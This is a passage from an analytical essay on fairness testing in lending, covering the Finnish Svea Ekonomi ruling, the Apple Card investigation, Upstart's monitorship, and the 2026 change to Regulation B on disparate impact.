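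One reply is that an experiment changes the lender's perception of the applicant's race, not the race itself. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) sets out this approach. The experiment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the applicant's race, so the applicant's earlier life stays the same. A researcher can change the name on a form however race is defined. Morla and colleagues take this position and say explicitly that swapping a name differs from changing race in a causal graph.

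This reply makes the experiments coherent but limits what they can show. Names also suggest social class, and when Morla and colleagues checked how people perceived the names in their study, perceived class tracked perceived race. The experiments therefore measure the effect of everything a name suggests. They also leave out earlier effects, such as the 8 points Ruth lost through lower savings.

Another reply is to ask about changing the mediators. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables*, ask how much of a racial inequality would remain if, for example, Black and white people had the same distribution of socioeconomic status. This question doesn't require imagining a person of a different race. Bothmann and colleagues use a similar idea in their fair world, which changes women's savings without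 changing their gender.

A gift of 4,000 dollars would raise Ruth's savings to 10,000, and she would clearly still be the same person. But this doesn't explain why 10,000 dollars is the right amount. An auditor who chooses that figure because men of her age and rank have it has already judged that women's lower savings are unfair, and the lender may disagree.

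## Investigations of named lenders

Paired applications show how a lender or a model treats invented applicants. In three disputes, people challenged systems lenders used on real customers: a statistical credit score in Finland, the Apple Card in New York, and the online lending platform Upstart.

### A refused purchase in Finland

In July 2015, the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man who was trying to buy building materials online. He was in his thirties, spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated rural area. He had no record of missed payments, and the company never asked about his income. When he asked why it had refused him, it first replied that it didn't have to give reasons, then that it had relied on a statistical score.

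AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the scoring system calculated how common poor credit records were in each population group and awarded points accordingly. Men got fewer points than women because they default more often, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. Age and place of residence also counted.

Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which ruled against the company in 2018 (case 216/2017). Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, report that the man would have got the credit if he had been a woman. AlgorithmWatch adds that being a Swedish speaker would also have been enough. Invented points, with a cutoff of 60, show how both can be true:

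| | Gender | Language | Residence | Age | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 12 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 55 | Refused |
| As a woman | 20 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 63 | Approved |
| As a Swedish speaker | 12 | 18 | 14 | 18 | 62 | Approved |
| Living in a town | 12 | 11 | 18 | 18 | 59 | Refused |

Gender and language each made the difference here, so the refusal had no single cause. The last row is a guess, because neither account reports that a different address or age would have got the man the credit. The tribunal did find that the company treated him less favourably than someone from a more urban area.

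Flipping an attribute was informative in this case because the formula included the attributes. The test may still have been incomplete, since if Swedish speakers tend to live in different places from Finnish speakers, a full counterfactual would change the man's address as well as his language. The tribunal didn't have to settle that, because changing one entry was enough to reverse the decision.

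The Ombudsman also presented group evidence. With the other variables held constant, the model still ranked Finnish speakers below Swedish speakers, and ethnic minorities with other first languages were also in a worse position. This agrees with the individual evidence. If the score is a sum of points, the two must agree, because every Finnish speaker loses the same number of points, though only applicants close to the cutoff are refused a loan because of it.

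### Why the tribunal rejected group statistics

The company argued that different treatment is lawful if it has an acceptable objective and uses proportionate means. The tribunal accepted the objective, since lenders are businesses and are legally expected to check creditworthiness. It rejected the means because, it said, creditworthiness concerns "an individual's credit behaviour, credit history, income level and assets", and a lender may not judge an applicant solely by other people's behaviour.

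Sargeant and Magnusson set out what the tribunal made of each attribute:

- **Gender:** European Union law forbids its use as an actuarial factor in financial services.
- **Language:** It separates people along ethnic lines in practice, and the company had no compelling justification for that.
- **Residence:** The company had not shown that general data about an area prove anything about one resident's ability to repay.
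- **Age:** It might be acceptable when assessing young people, but not as the company had used it.

Every credit score relies on group statistics. For example, a lender treats high savings as a good sign because other people with high savings have repaid. But this score contained almost nothing about the man's own finances. The tribunal listed facts the company could have used instead, including his income, spending, debts, assets and type of employment contract. AlgorithmWatch interprets the ruling to mean that a lender may still calculate a purely statistical score but can't base a refusal on that alone.

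Sargeant and Magnusson offer a more mathematical reading. Let $\hat p$ be a model's estimate of an applicant's risk, $p$ the true risk, $A$ the protected attribute and $L$ the legitimate features, such as income. Their condition, conditional estimation parity, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p - p \mid A, L] = \mathbb{E}[\hat p - p \mid L].$$

Among applicants with the same legitimate features, the model's average error should be the same in every group. They conclude that the Finnish score failed this condition because it ranked the two language groups differently when other variables were equal. But that evidence shows only that the scores differed. If Finnish speakers defaulted more often than applicants in the other language group with the same features, the scores could differ while the average errors stayed equal.

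Using a forbidden attribute can even help a lender meet the condition. The American online lender that Coots and colleagues audited obeyed the law on inputs by leaving gender out of its model, but it failed the condition because the model then overestimated women's risk. The tribunal's reasoning would apply to the Finnish score even if the score used the correct default rate for every group.

The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros to enforce the ban. The broadcaster MTV Uutiset reported that the company had six months to comply. The company did not appeal. Finland's data protection ombudsman separately ordered the company to explain the logic of its automated decisions to a person who had complained, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

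The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman said in comments published by Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, that other lenders were using similar scores. Some may not have changed much since. The *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) by FIN-FSA, Finland's financial supervisor, found that some lenders had never checked their scoring criteria against equality law, though all of them used income data appropriately. Under amendments due to take effect in November 2026, refused consumers can generally get the reasons in writing on request, which the man in this case had to fight for.

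### The Apple Card and the couples who complained

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, and Goldman Sachs decided who got one and on what terms. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Goldman Sachs had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple described a similar gap in his household. Within days, Goldman Sachs reviewed both couples' files again and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

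The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes two kinds of review. First, the department ran a regression on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Second, it asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department. The bank named factors such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments. The department found that the decisions were consistent with the bank's policy and that none of the factors was unlawful.

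The regression tests whether equal files get equal treatment on average. The review of complaints tests whether a particular person's file contains a lawful reason for the decision. A lender can pass both while women get much less credit than men. Suppose a card issuer gives everyone a limit of $2,000 and adds $8,000 for people named on a mortgage:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Named on a mortgage | 60% | 30% |
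| Limit with a mortgage | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Limit without one | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Average limit | $6,800 | $4,400 |

The average woman's credit limit is $2,400 lower than the average man's, even though a regression that controls for mortgages finds no effect of gender. If a woman complains that her husband got a $10,000 limit and she got $2,000, the issuer can point out that only he is named on their mortgage.

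The real complaints resembled this. The department found that spouses who shared their finances typically had different credit scores. Sometimes only one was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. It explained that lenders treat a longer and more varied credit history as a sign of reliability. But if gender influences whose name goes on the mortgage, credit history is a mediator, and holding it constant removes part of the effect of gender. Neither review tested for that. The department acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination, and it called for stronger laws.

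The same problem weakens the department's finding on disparate impact, which it defined as unequal outcomes from a neutral policy. In the invented example, the neutral policy is the mortgage rule, and controlling for mortgages hides its effect. A fuller test would first measure the whole gap between women and men, then determine whether the lender needs the rule and whether another rule would predict repayment as well with a smaller gap. The department's report doesn't mention any search for such a rule. It also gives no approval rates, average limits or regression coefficients, and doesn't explain how the department identified applicants' sex, which American card issuers aren't allowed to ask about.

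The regression also could not settle the original complaint, because it covered 400,000 New York applicants and the entrepreneur's family lived in another state. Unlike New York, that state has community property law, which treats most property acquired during a marriage as belonging to both spouses. Almost all the people who complained had found credit easy to get before and were surprised by the bank's decision, so their files provide little information about women with poor access to credit.

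The raised limits show that the bank was willing to lend these women far more than its model had offered. This doesn't prove that the first offers were discriminatory, because a bank facing bad publicity might have raised the limits anyway.

The department criticised the bank for poor customer service and transparency. Federal law required lenders to explain refusals but not low limits, so many customers did not know why they had received their terms. The bank dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing, and later started a programme to help refused applicants qualify. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and the bank had approved nearly 5,000 of them.

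### The price of a college at Upstart

Upstart's model uses information about applicants' education as well as their credit history. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020) tested how the choice of college affected its prices. The centre, an American advocacy group, invented a 24-year-old New Yorker with a bachelor's degree, a job as an analyst, a salary of $50,000 and $5,000 in savings, who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student loans. It submitted dozens of applications, KPBS (2020) reported, and changed only the college. These are the offers for a five-year loan:

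| | New York University | Howard University | New Mexico State University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual percentage rate | 16.34% | 21.29% | 19.23% |
| Origination fee | $1,231 | $1,960 | $1,862 |
| Total repaid | $42,287 | $45,785 | $44,011 |
| Extra cost, as reported | – | $3,499 | $1,724 |

Howard is a historically Black university, and nearly 59% of New Mexico State's students are Latino. Over three years instead of five, the Howard graduate would pay only $583 more than the New York University graduate.

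The centre calls these figures minimums, because the fee comes out of the $30,000. The New York University graduate has $28,769 left to pay off old loans and the Howard graduate has $28,040. If the Howard graduate borrowed enough on the same terms to have $28,769 as well, the total cost would be about $46,975, and the gap would grow from $3,499 to about $4,700.

If Upstart's rates did not change between applications, these offers show that the college affected this borrower's price, but they don't show that race did. The applications were for the same invented man, and a white Howard graduate with the same finances would presumably have got the same offer as a Black one. At the time, Upstart grouped colleges by the average admission test scores of their new students, so a mostly white college with scores like Howard's might have led to the same price. Comparing offers for the two colleges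 would test this.

Charging graduates more for loans because their colleges have lower average test scores could still have a disparate impact. A review from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that minority students are concentrated in those colleges. The higher prices would therefore fall more heavily on minority graduates, whatever the lender's reason for charging them.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had relied on a different comparison. In 2017 it told Upstart that it had no present intention of taking action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In return, Upstart reported how its model's decisions compared with those of a hypothetical model that used traditional credit data and no machine learning, as the Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments* describes. The Student Borrower Protection Center correctly objected that this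 comparison does not isolate the effect of education data. For example, the traditional model might approve 30% of Black applicants and Upstart's 35%, when Upstart's would approve 38% without the education data. The company could then truthfully report an improvement even though using education data led it to reject some Black applicants it would otherwise have approved.

### What the monitor found

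Upstart disputed the centre's findings, but in December 2020 it agreed to outside testing. The agreement made the law firm Relman Colfax a neutral monitor (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The Fund, a civil rights organisation, was also a party to the agreement. By then Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by test scores and was using their graduates' median income instead, so the monitor tested a different model from the one that produced the offers above.

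Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) describes a further adjustment for minority-serving colleges. Upstart compared each college's graduate income with the average for its own type. For example, if graduates of minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and other graduates earn $50,000, the model would treat a minority-serving college at $44,000 like another college at $55,000, because both are 10% above their averages. But Upstart counted a college as minority-serving only if at least 80% of its students belonged to the same minority group. New Mexico State, one of the three universities in the centre's case study, is well below that threshold.

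Upstart's fair lending monitor, Relman Colfax, compared approval rates for Black and non-Hispanic white applicants. It found a statistically significant gap that was also large enough to count as practically significant under its guidelines. The comparison did not adjust for creditworthiness, so the gap includes differences in credit history, which the New York regulator's regression on Apple Card data had held constant. Relman Colfax said that such a gap does not by itself show a legal violation. Upstart called the gap an industry-wide problem with roots in decades of racial inequality, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

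The results on price were milder. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) reported that Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced some higher rates, but that the differences were too small to count as practically significant. The parties' joint announcement, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), slightly overstated this result by saying that the monitor had found no pricing disparities.

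Relman Colfax also looked for close proxies, which are inputs that help a model predict risk solely or largely because they reveal a protected attribute. It found no good evidence of any. Some inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but that didn't appear to be why they helped predict risk. Relman Colfax could not rule proxies out, because it tested inputs one at a time and a machine-learning model can combine several harmless-looking inputs into a proxy.

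The small average price differences are consistent with the centre's $3,499 figure. The model had changed, and a large effect on a few people can also almost disappear in an average. If 2% of Black borrowers had gone to colleges that added 4.95 percentage points to their rate, as Howard did for the invented borrower, the average rate for Black borrowers would rise by only about 0.1 points.

At Upstart, a higher interest rate could also lead to a refusal. The model predicted the applicant's risk and then calculated a rate. If that rate was above the maximum at every eligible lender, Upstart refused the application. Suppose the highest maximum is 30%. A weak applicant whose rate would be 27% as a New York University graduate and 32% as a Howard graduate gets a loan only in the first case. An auditor who compares only the rates on approved loans will miss that refusal.

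### The dispute over less discriminatory models

The approval gap led the monitor to look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that would meet Upstart's legitimate business needs with a smaller gap. According to Relman Colfax, American disparate impact law requires a lender to use such an alternative if it can. The monitor found a model that would probably have qualified, but Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was complete. Relman Colfax therefore recommended that Upstart search for alternatives to its current and future models in the same way.

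Upstart accepted nearly all of the recommendations from its monitor, Relman Colfax, including criteria for searching for alternative models. The two could not agree on how accurate an alternative has to be. Suppose the existing model scores 0.700 for accuracy, with a margin of error from 0.694 to 0.706, and an alternative scores 0.697 but raises the approval rate for Black applicants from 40% to 44%. The alternative would fail a rule that required it to match the measured 0.700. Relman Colfax would treat the two models as comparable because the alternative is likely to perform within the existing model's range. Upstart argued that this approach would compromise accuracy too much.

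There is a statistical case for Upstart's concern. Two models tested on the same applicants tend to make the same mistakes, so an auditor can measure the difference between their scores more precisely than either score alone:

$$\text{Var}(S_1 - S_2) = \text{Var}(S_1) + \text{Var}(S_2) - 2\,\text{Cov}(S_1, S_2).$$

If each score has a standard error of 0.003 and the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 0.001. The alternative's shortfall of 0.003 is then probably real, even though its score of 0.697 lies within the existing model's range. A lender that accepted a loss this size at every update could end up with a much worse model.

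As the monitor framed it, the legal question is whether the alternative model would reasonably meet the lender's needs, and it may do so even with a small, real loss of accuracy. Developers usually pick the existing model because it scored best, so its score is probably partly luck. Relman Colfax warned that if alternatives must match the existing model exactly, lenders "may rarely if ever" adopt one, but it conceded that a court might side with Upstart. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point.

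A less discriminatory model is a remedy for a group, but it can leave some individuals worse off. If approvals rise from 400 to 440 out of 1,000 Black applicants, the new model may have approved 60 people the old one refused and refused 20 the old one had approved. Those 20 could reasonably ask why a fairer model denied them a loan. The search for a less discriminatory model also considers only other models. Sargeant and Magnusson argue that lenders should consider other ways of deciding too, including doing without an algorithm. The Finnish company, for example, could have asked its customers what they earned.

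### Comparing the investigations

| | Finland | Apple Card | Upstart, college test | Upstart, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | How the score awarded points | Applicant data, policies and the bank's explanations | Public website | Model and applicant data |
| Attribute changed | Gender, language | None | College | None in the group comparison |
| People covered | One refused man, with evidence on language groups | Nearly 400,000 New Yorkers, and people who complained | One invented borrower | Upstart's applicants |
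| Result | Unlawful discrimination | No violation found | Higher prices for some colleges | Approval gap for Black applicants |
| Remedy | Ban, backed by a conditional fine | Faster appeals and clearer explanations | Pressure that led to the monitorship | New testing rules, with the accuracy dispute unresolved |

The Student Borrower Protection Center had the least access of these investigators. It could show exactly how much one fact added to one borrower's costs, but not how many real people had paid extra. Somebody with the monitor's access could find out by rerunning every real application with a different college and recording which decisions changed. The results would identify the affected applicants and show how many were Black and how many were white. They would not account for any influence race may have had on which college each person attended.

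The Finnish man had the strongest individual evidence. He could prove that he would have received the credit if either his gender or his language had been different, but the tribunal's ban and fine were meant to protect later applicants. The two women in the Apple Card dispute benefited more personally, getting higher limits within days without proving discrimination. Sixteen months later, the regulator found that the bank had not broken the law.

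## What courts and supervisors accept as proof

The investigators in Finland, in New York and at Upstart reached different results partly because they applied different legal tests. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers loans to buy or improve a home and loans secured by one. Both ban disparate treatment, and for decades federal regulators read both as banning disparate impact too. An applicant needs different evidence to prove each kind of discrimination.

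### Treatment and impact

To prove disparate treatment, an applicant must show that the lender treated her worse because of a protected attribute, though not that it was hostile to her group. Sometimes she has direct evidence, such as a gender entry in the scoring formula. More often the evidence is circumstantial, and many courts then borrow a three-step test from a 1973 employment case, *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*:

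1. The applicant shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she was qualified, that the lender refused her, and that it went on lending to similar people outside the group.
2. The lender gives a lawful reason for the refusal. It does not have to prove the reason.
3. The applicant proves that the reason is a pretext for discrimination.

Not every court uses this test for loans. In *Latimore v. Citibank* (1998), the federal appeals court in Chicago declined to apply it unchanged to lending, because borrowers, unlike job applicants, usually don't compete with each other.

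Ruth would struggle with the first step, showing that she was qualified, because the lender will measure that by the score she is disputing. Her best evidence would be a man the lender approved with a score of 60, the kind of case examiners look for in a comparative file review.

A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent. The applicant identifies a neutral policy and shows that it disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender must then show that the policy meets a legitimate business need, and it still loses if a less discriminatory policy would meet that need. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims, but said that a statistical gap is not enough unless the plaintiff identifies the policy that causes it.

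| Evidence | For a treatment claim | For an impact claim |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the gender entry changes the score | Strong | Little use |
| The lender approved a man with a weaker file | Strong, unless the lender can explain it | Little use |
| Women have a lower approval rate | Weak, unless the women and men are comparable | The usual starting point |
| Another model would serve the lender as well with a smaller gap | Little use | Can decide the case |
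| A woman's score rises in a world where gender doesn't affect savings | Weak | May help explain the group gap |

Group statistics can support a treatment claim, but only if they rule out innocent explanations. In the first section's example, the lender approved 60% of 1,000 men and 45% of 1,000 women. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives

$$z = \frac{0.60 - 0.45}{\sqrt{0.525 \times 0.475 \times \left(\frac{1}{1000} + \frac{1}{1000}\right)}} \approx 6.7.$$

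In employment cases, the Supreme Court has treated gaps of more than two or three standard deviations as hard to attribute to chance. The gap at Ruth's lender is 6.7 standard deviations, so the lender can't credibly attribute it to chance. It could still argue that the women had saved less, since a neutral rule would then produce the same gap.

### A true average and a fair total

The employment case *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) deals directly with the conflict between individuals and groups. A city department made women pay almost 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average, which makes their pensions cost more. Nobody disputed the average, but the Supreme Court held that the policy broke the law because the statute protects individuals. Many women die younger than the average man, and these women had taken home less pay throughout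 their careers but would never collect the extra years of pension that supposedly justified it.

*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned a group result that favoured the plaintiffs' group. Connecticut required candidates for supervisor posts to pass a written test before it would consider them further:

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
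| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) |

In *Teal*, the state argued that it had promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white candidates, so the test had not harmed Black candidates as a group. The Court rejected this defence by five votes to four. It reasoned that a Black candidate who failed an unjustified test had lost the chance to compete, and that promoting other Black candidates did not restore it. The dissenters replied that an impact claim is by nature about a group, so the group's overall result ought to count. They had a point, because individuals need group evidence, in this case the pass rates, to establish the right that *Teal* gives them.

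The reasoning in *Manhart* applies fairly well to credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lets a statistically sound scoring system use age, within limits, but no other protected attribute. A lender therefore can't use gender to charge men more, even if men default more often. This protects men who would have repaid, but it can cost women money, because it stops lenders like the one Coots and colleagues audited from using gender to correct overestimates of women's risk.

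However, *Manhart* forbids only averages based on a protected attribute. A lender may still judge Ruth by how other people with 6,000 dollars have repaid, even if she is more reliable than they are. The Finnish tribunal went further, objecting to judging an applicant solely by other people's behaviour.

*Teal* is harder to apply to lending. It fits a lender that refuses everyone with less than 5,000 dollars in savings before scoring the rest, because such a rule is a separate barrier, like the test in that case. Ruth's lender instead adds savings and age into one score, so an older applicant can make up for low savings. *Teal* also relied on a clause of the employment statute that covers practices which deprive people of opportunities, and whether the credit statute covers effects in this way is now in dispute.

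### The 2026 change to Regulation B

From 1977, Regulation B contained a statement that Congress had intended an "effects test", meaning disparate impact, to apply to decisions on creditworthiness. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published in April and effective from 21 July, replaced that statement with one that the Act does not provide for the test. Under the new official commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic.

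The CFPB bases this mainly on the wording of the credit statute, which bars discrimination against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and so on. It contrasts this wording with the employment statute, which covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" employees, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute has no such phrase. The agency also worries that fear of impact claims leads lenders to consider race and sex when designing policies, which it thinks may raise constitutional problems.

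Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Opponents cited a 1976 Senate report that left courts free to consider the effects of a lender's practices and named the leading employment case on disparate impact as a guide. The CFPB replied that the statute has no effects test and that a committee report can't add one.

A harder objection is that the Supreme Court, in *Inclusive Communities*, allowed impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending, which has no effects wording either. The CFPB answers that this section has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal, and that the credit statute has no equivalent. That distinction is reasonable, but the agency concedes that the Court barely analysed the section's wording, so it is hard to know how much the exemption mattered to the decision.

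The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims with little analysis, and two others have assumed without deciding that the Act allows them. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so an applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim, but she has to persuade the judge that the CFPB's reading is wrong.

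Two lawsuits ask courts to strike down the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington before it took effect. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, they argue that the rule conflicts with the statute, that the agency's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, and that its acting director had no authority to issue it. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second suit, in Massachusetts, as Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced. (NCLC, the National Consumer Law Center, is an advocacy group and represents the plaintiffs in the second case.)

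Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. The housing department proposed in January to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation. Repeal would not undo the 2015 Supreme Court decision, so NCLC advises lawyers that they can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other home loans.

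Every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, though not all of them allow disparate-impact claims. According to NCLC, New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a policy with a disparate impact may be illegal there. Place (2026) reported in September, in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*, that California's legislature had passed a bill to step up enforcement in lending and housing.

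Whether Ruth has an impact claim may therefore depend on her collateral and where she lives. She could use the Fair Housing Act if her loan were secured on her house. For an unsecured personal loan, she would need a state law that recognises such claims or a federal judge who rejects the new rule.

### What the change does to individual evidence

With disparate-impact claims in doubt, evidence of how a lender treated one person becomes more valuable. But many counterfactual gaps are not evidence of treatment, so this does not apply to them.

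Two versions of Ruth's lender could produce the same 8-point gap for different reasons. In the first, the formula includes gender, and an attribute flip adds 8 points to her score. This is disparate treatment. In the second, the formula leaves gender out, but the full counterfactual adds 8 points because Ruth would have had more savings as a man. This is much closer to a disparate impact claim, because savings is a neutral criterion that works against women, who have less saved. Under the new rule, the second gap would not support a claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Neither would most of a fair-world gap, or gaps that run through income.

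Ruth might argue that savings are a proxy for sex, since half the weight the lender puts on savings is there only because people with high savings are more often men. But that weight came from a regression, and the new commentary requires intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that knowing a policy will hurt women is not enough to prove intent, and that the decision-maker must have chosen the policy at least partly because it would hurt them. If courts apply that standard here, Ruth would need emails, design documents or testimony about why the lender kept the weight, because a causal model of her savings can't show what the lender's staff intended.

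According to the new commentary, scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment, and the risk arises when staff add their own discretion. A fully automated lender that leaves out protected attributes will therefore pass the remaining test, for disparate treatment, almost automatically. A lender that used a language model to read applications might fail, because the model's output could depend on an applicant's name or neighbourhood.

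Group evidence still has some value in disparate treatment cases. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone can't establish disparate treatment, but the agency declined and left the question to the courts.

One part of the rule requires individual counterfactuals from lenders that run special purpose credit programmes, which the Act allows for groups that would otherwise have difficulty getting loans. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes. That appears to rule out offering women loans based on their privilege scores, which Bothmann and colleagues' proposal for affirmative action might suggest, if the lender needs to know an applicant's sex to calculate the score.

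A for-profit programme may still use other protected characteristics, such as age or religion. But for every participant, the lender must provide evidence that without the programme they would not get the credit "as a result of those specific characteristics". Suppose a bank wants to help applicants over 62, and it normally approves 50% of them and 60% of younger applicants. Even if age caused the whole difference, it would explain only some of the refusals, and the approval rates don't identify which ones. The bank could easily provide the evidence if its own formula deducted points for age, but then it would already have been discriminating. NCLC expects for-profit programmes to disappear in practice.

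A refused applicant may also be unable to use the lender's own tests, even if they provide the most direct evidence of treatment. To encourage lenders to check themselves, the Act bars applicants and agencies that allege a violation from obtaining the results of qualifying self-tests. This privilege covers tests that create new information, such as paired enquiries, but not analyses of existing loan files.

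### What the reasons for a refusal reveal

A refused applicant has a right to reasons, and the 2026 rule left that right unchanged. Under Regulation B, a lender must generally notify her within 30 days and either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. The official commentary suggests giving no more than four reasons and does not require the lender to explain how or why each one counted against her.

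The commentary also describes ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a score. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose the typical person who just passed at Ruth's lender is 45 and has 10,250 dollars:

| | Ruth's points | Just-passing applicant's points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 36 | 36 | 0 |
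| Age | 12 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Savings | 12 | 20.5 | 8.5 |
| Total | 60 | 70 | 10 |

The lender's letter would say that Ruth's savings were too low, which is true and shows her what to improve. But a 40-year-old man with 6,000 dollars would get the same letter. The lender compares Ruth with people who passed, without changing anyone's gender or asking why she had 6,000 dollars. The letter would be equally accurate whether her gender had reduced her savings by 4,000 dollars or not at all.

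The commentary also allows a comparison with the average applicant, which could change the order of the reasons when a score has many factors. Neither list of reasons would be a test for discrimination, because a lender that secretly took points off for women could omit gender and give the next largest shortfall instead.

Reasons are more useful as a starting point for a treatment claim. If the lender told Ruth that her savings were too low and then approved a similar man with savings of 5,000 dollars, she would have evidence of pretext. She would have more evidence if the lender gave a different reason in court. But she would need other people's files to find the man, and applicants rarely have those. Examiners do, and they can also compare reasons across groups. This could reveal patterns like the vague reasons that one of Agarwal and colleagues' models produced for minority neighbourhoods.

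### How American lenders test themselves

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how American lenders look for discrimination. They held the interviews before the 2026 rule and spoke to nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. Every interviewee at an institution covered by the fair lending laws described a team responsible for compliance.

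To prevent disparate treatment, these teams remove protected attributes from a model's inputs, then check whether each remaining input is closely correlated with a protected attribute and whether it has a sensible connection to credit. Some keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. In the toy example, savings have a correlation of about 0.71 with gender among people of the same age, which is high enough to attract a reviewer's attention. But savings also clearly indicate ability to repay, so the reviewer would probably allow them.

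Teams testing for disparate impact compare groups, using measures such as the adverse impact ratio. They commonly estimate race from surnames and addresses. One lender accepted a gap between groups if the model's predictions differed by no more than the groups' past default rates. None of these tests estimates what decision a particular applicant would have received in another group.

The methods varied widely because regulators had given little detailed guidance. When a test revealed a gap, most teams removed one input at a time and retrained the model. A few generated thousands of alternative models. Some lenders would accept no loss of accuracy, and business managers could overrule the fair lending team. Many lenders kept demographic data away from the people who built the models because they feared that using it would count as disparate treatment. One engineer said developers were told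 to change a model but weren't allowed to see what was wrong with it.

Interviewees said that regulators' examinations influenced this work more than lawsuits did. A lawyer at one lender said, "we go through fair lending exams all the time". This suggests that the federal retreat will affect lenders more than you would expect from the surviving legal claims. A mortgage borrower can still sue over disparate impact, but if examiners stop asking for the analysis, some lenders may stop doing it. Others will probably continue because of state law. Mondaq's legal advice article *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns lenders not to abandon the analysis.

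### The French supervisor's preference for groups

European supervisors have also found group measures easier to use. In July 2026, France's banking and insurance supervisor, the ACPR, invited comments on *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper by three of its staff that is not an official position. Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) find individual fairness attractive in theory, partly because it should let a model follow each person's risk more closely. But they think it rests on two assumptions that are hard to check: that there is an objective measure of how similar two applicants are, and that the training data represent reality without discriminatory bias. They therefore concentrate on group measures.

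These are good objections to comparing Ruth with similar men, but they apply less well to comparing her with herself as a man, which needs a causal graph instead of a similarity measure. Chhun and colleagues mention that approach only in a footnote, where they cite Rosenblatt and Witter's disputed claim that it is equivalent to demographic parity.

Choosing group measures doesn't remove the question of which individuals get loans. Chhun and colleagues give an example with 100 applicants in each of two groups, of whom 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay. A bank adjusts its model to satisfy one group condition at a time:

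| Condition | Good borrowers approved in A (of 80) | Good borrowers approved in B (of 50) | Defaulters approved in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | 60 | 50 | 0 and 10 |
| Equal error rates | 72 | 45 | 2 and 5 |
| Predictions equally reliable in both groups | 76 | 38 | 4 and 2 |

Twelve people in group B who would repay get a loan under the first condition and are turned down under the third. Each condition is a recognised form of group fairness, so a bank can cite one whether it lends to those twelve or turns them down.

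Chhun and colleagues recommend combining attributes, such as sex and age, since a model can look fair to women overall while disadvantaging women under 25. They warn that smaller groups give less reliable statistics, and that very fine divisions shift the analysis towards individuals.

### European duties on credit scoring

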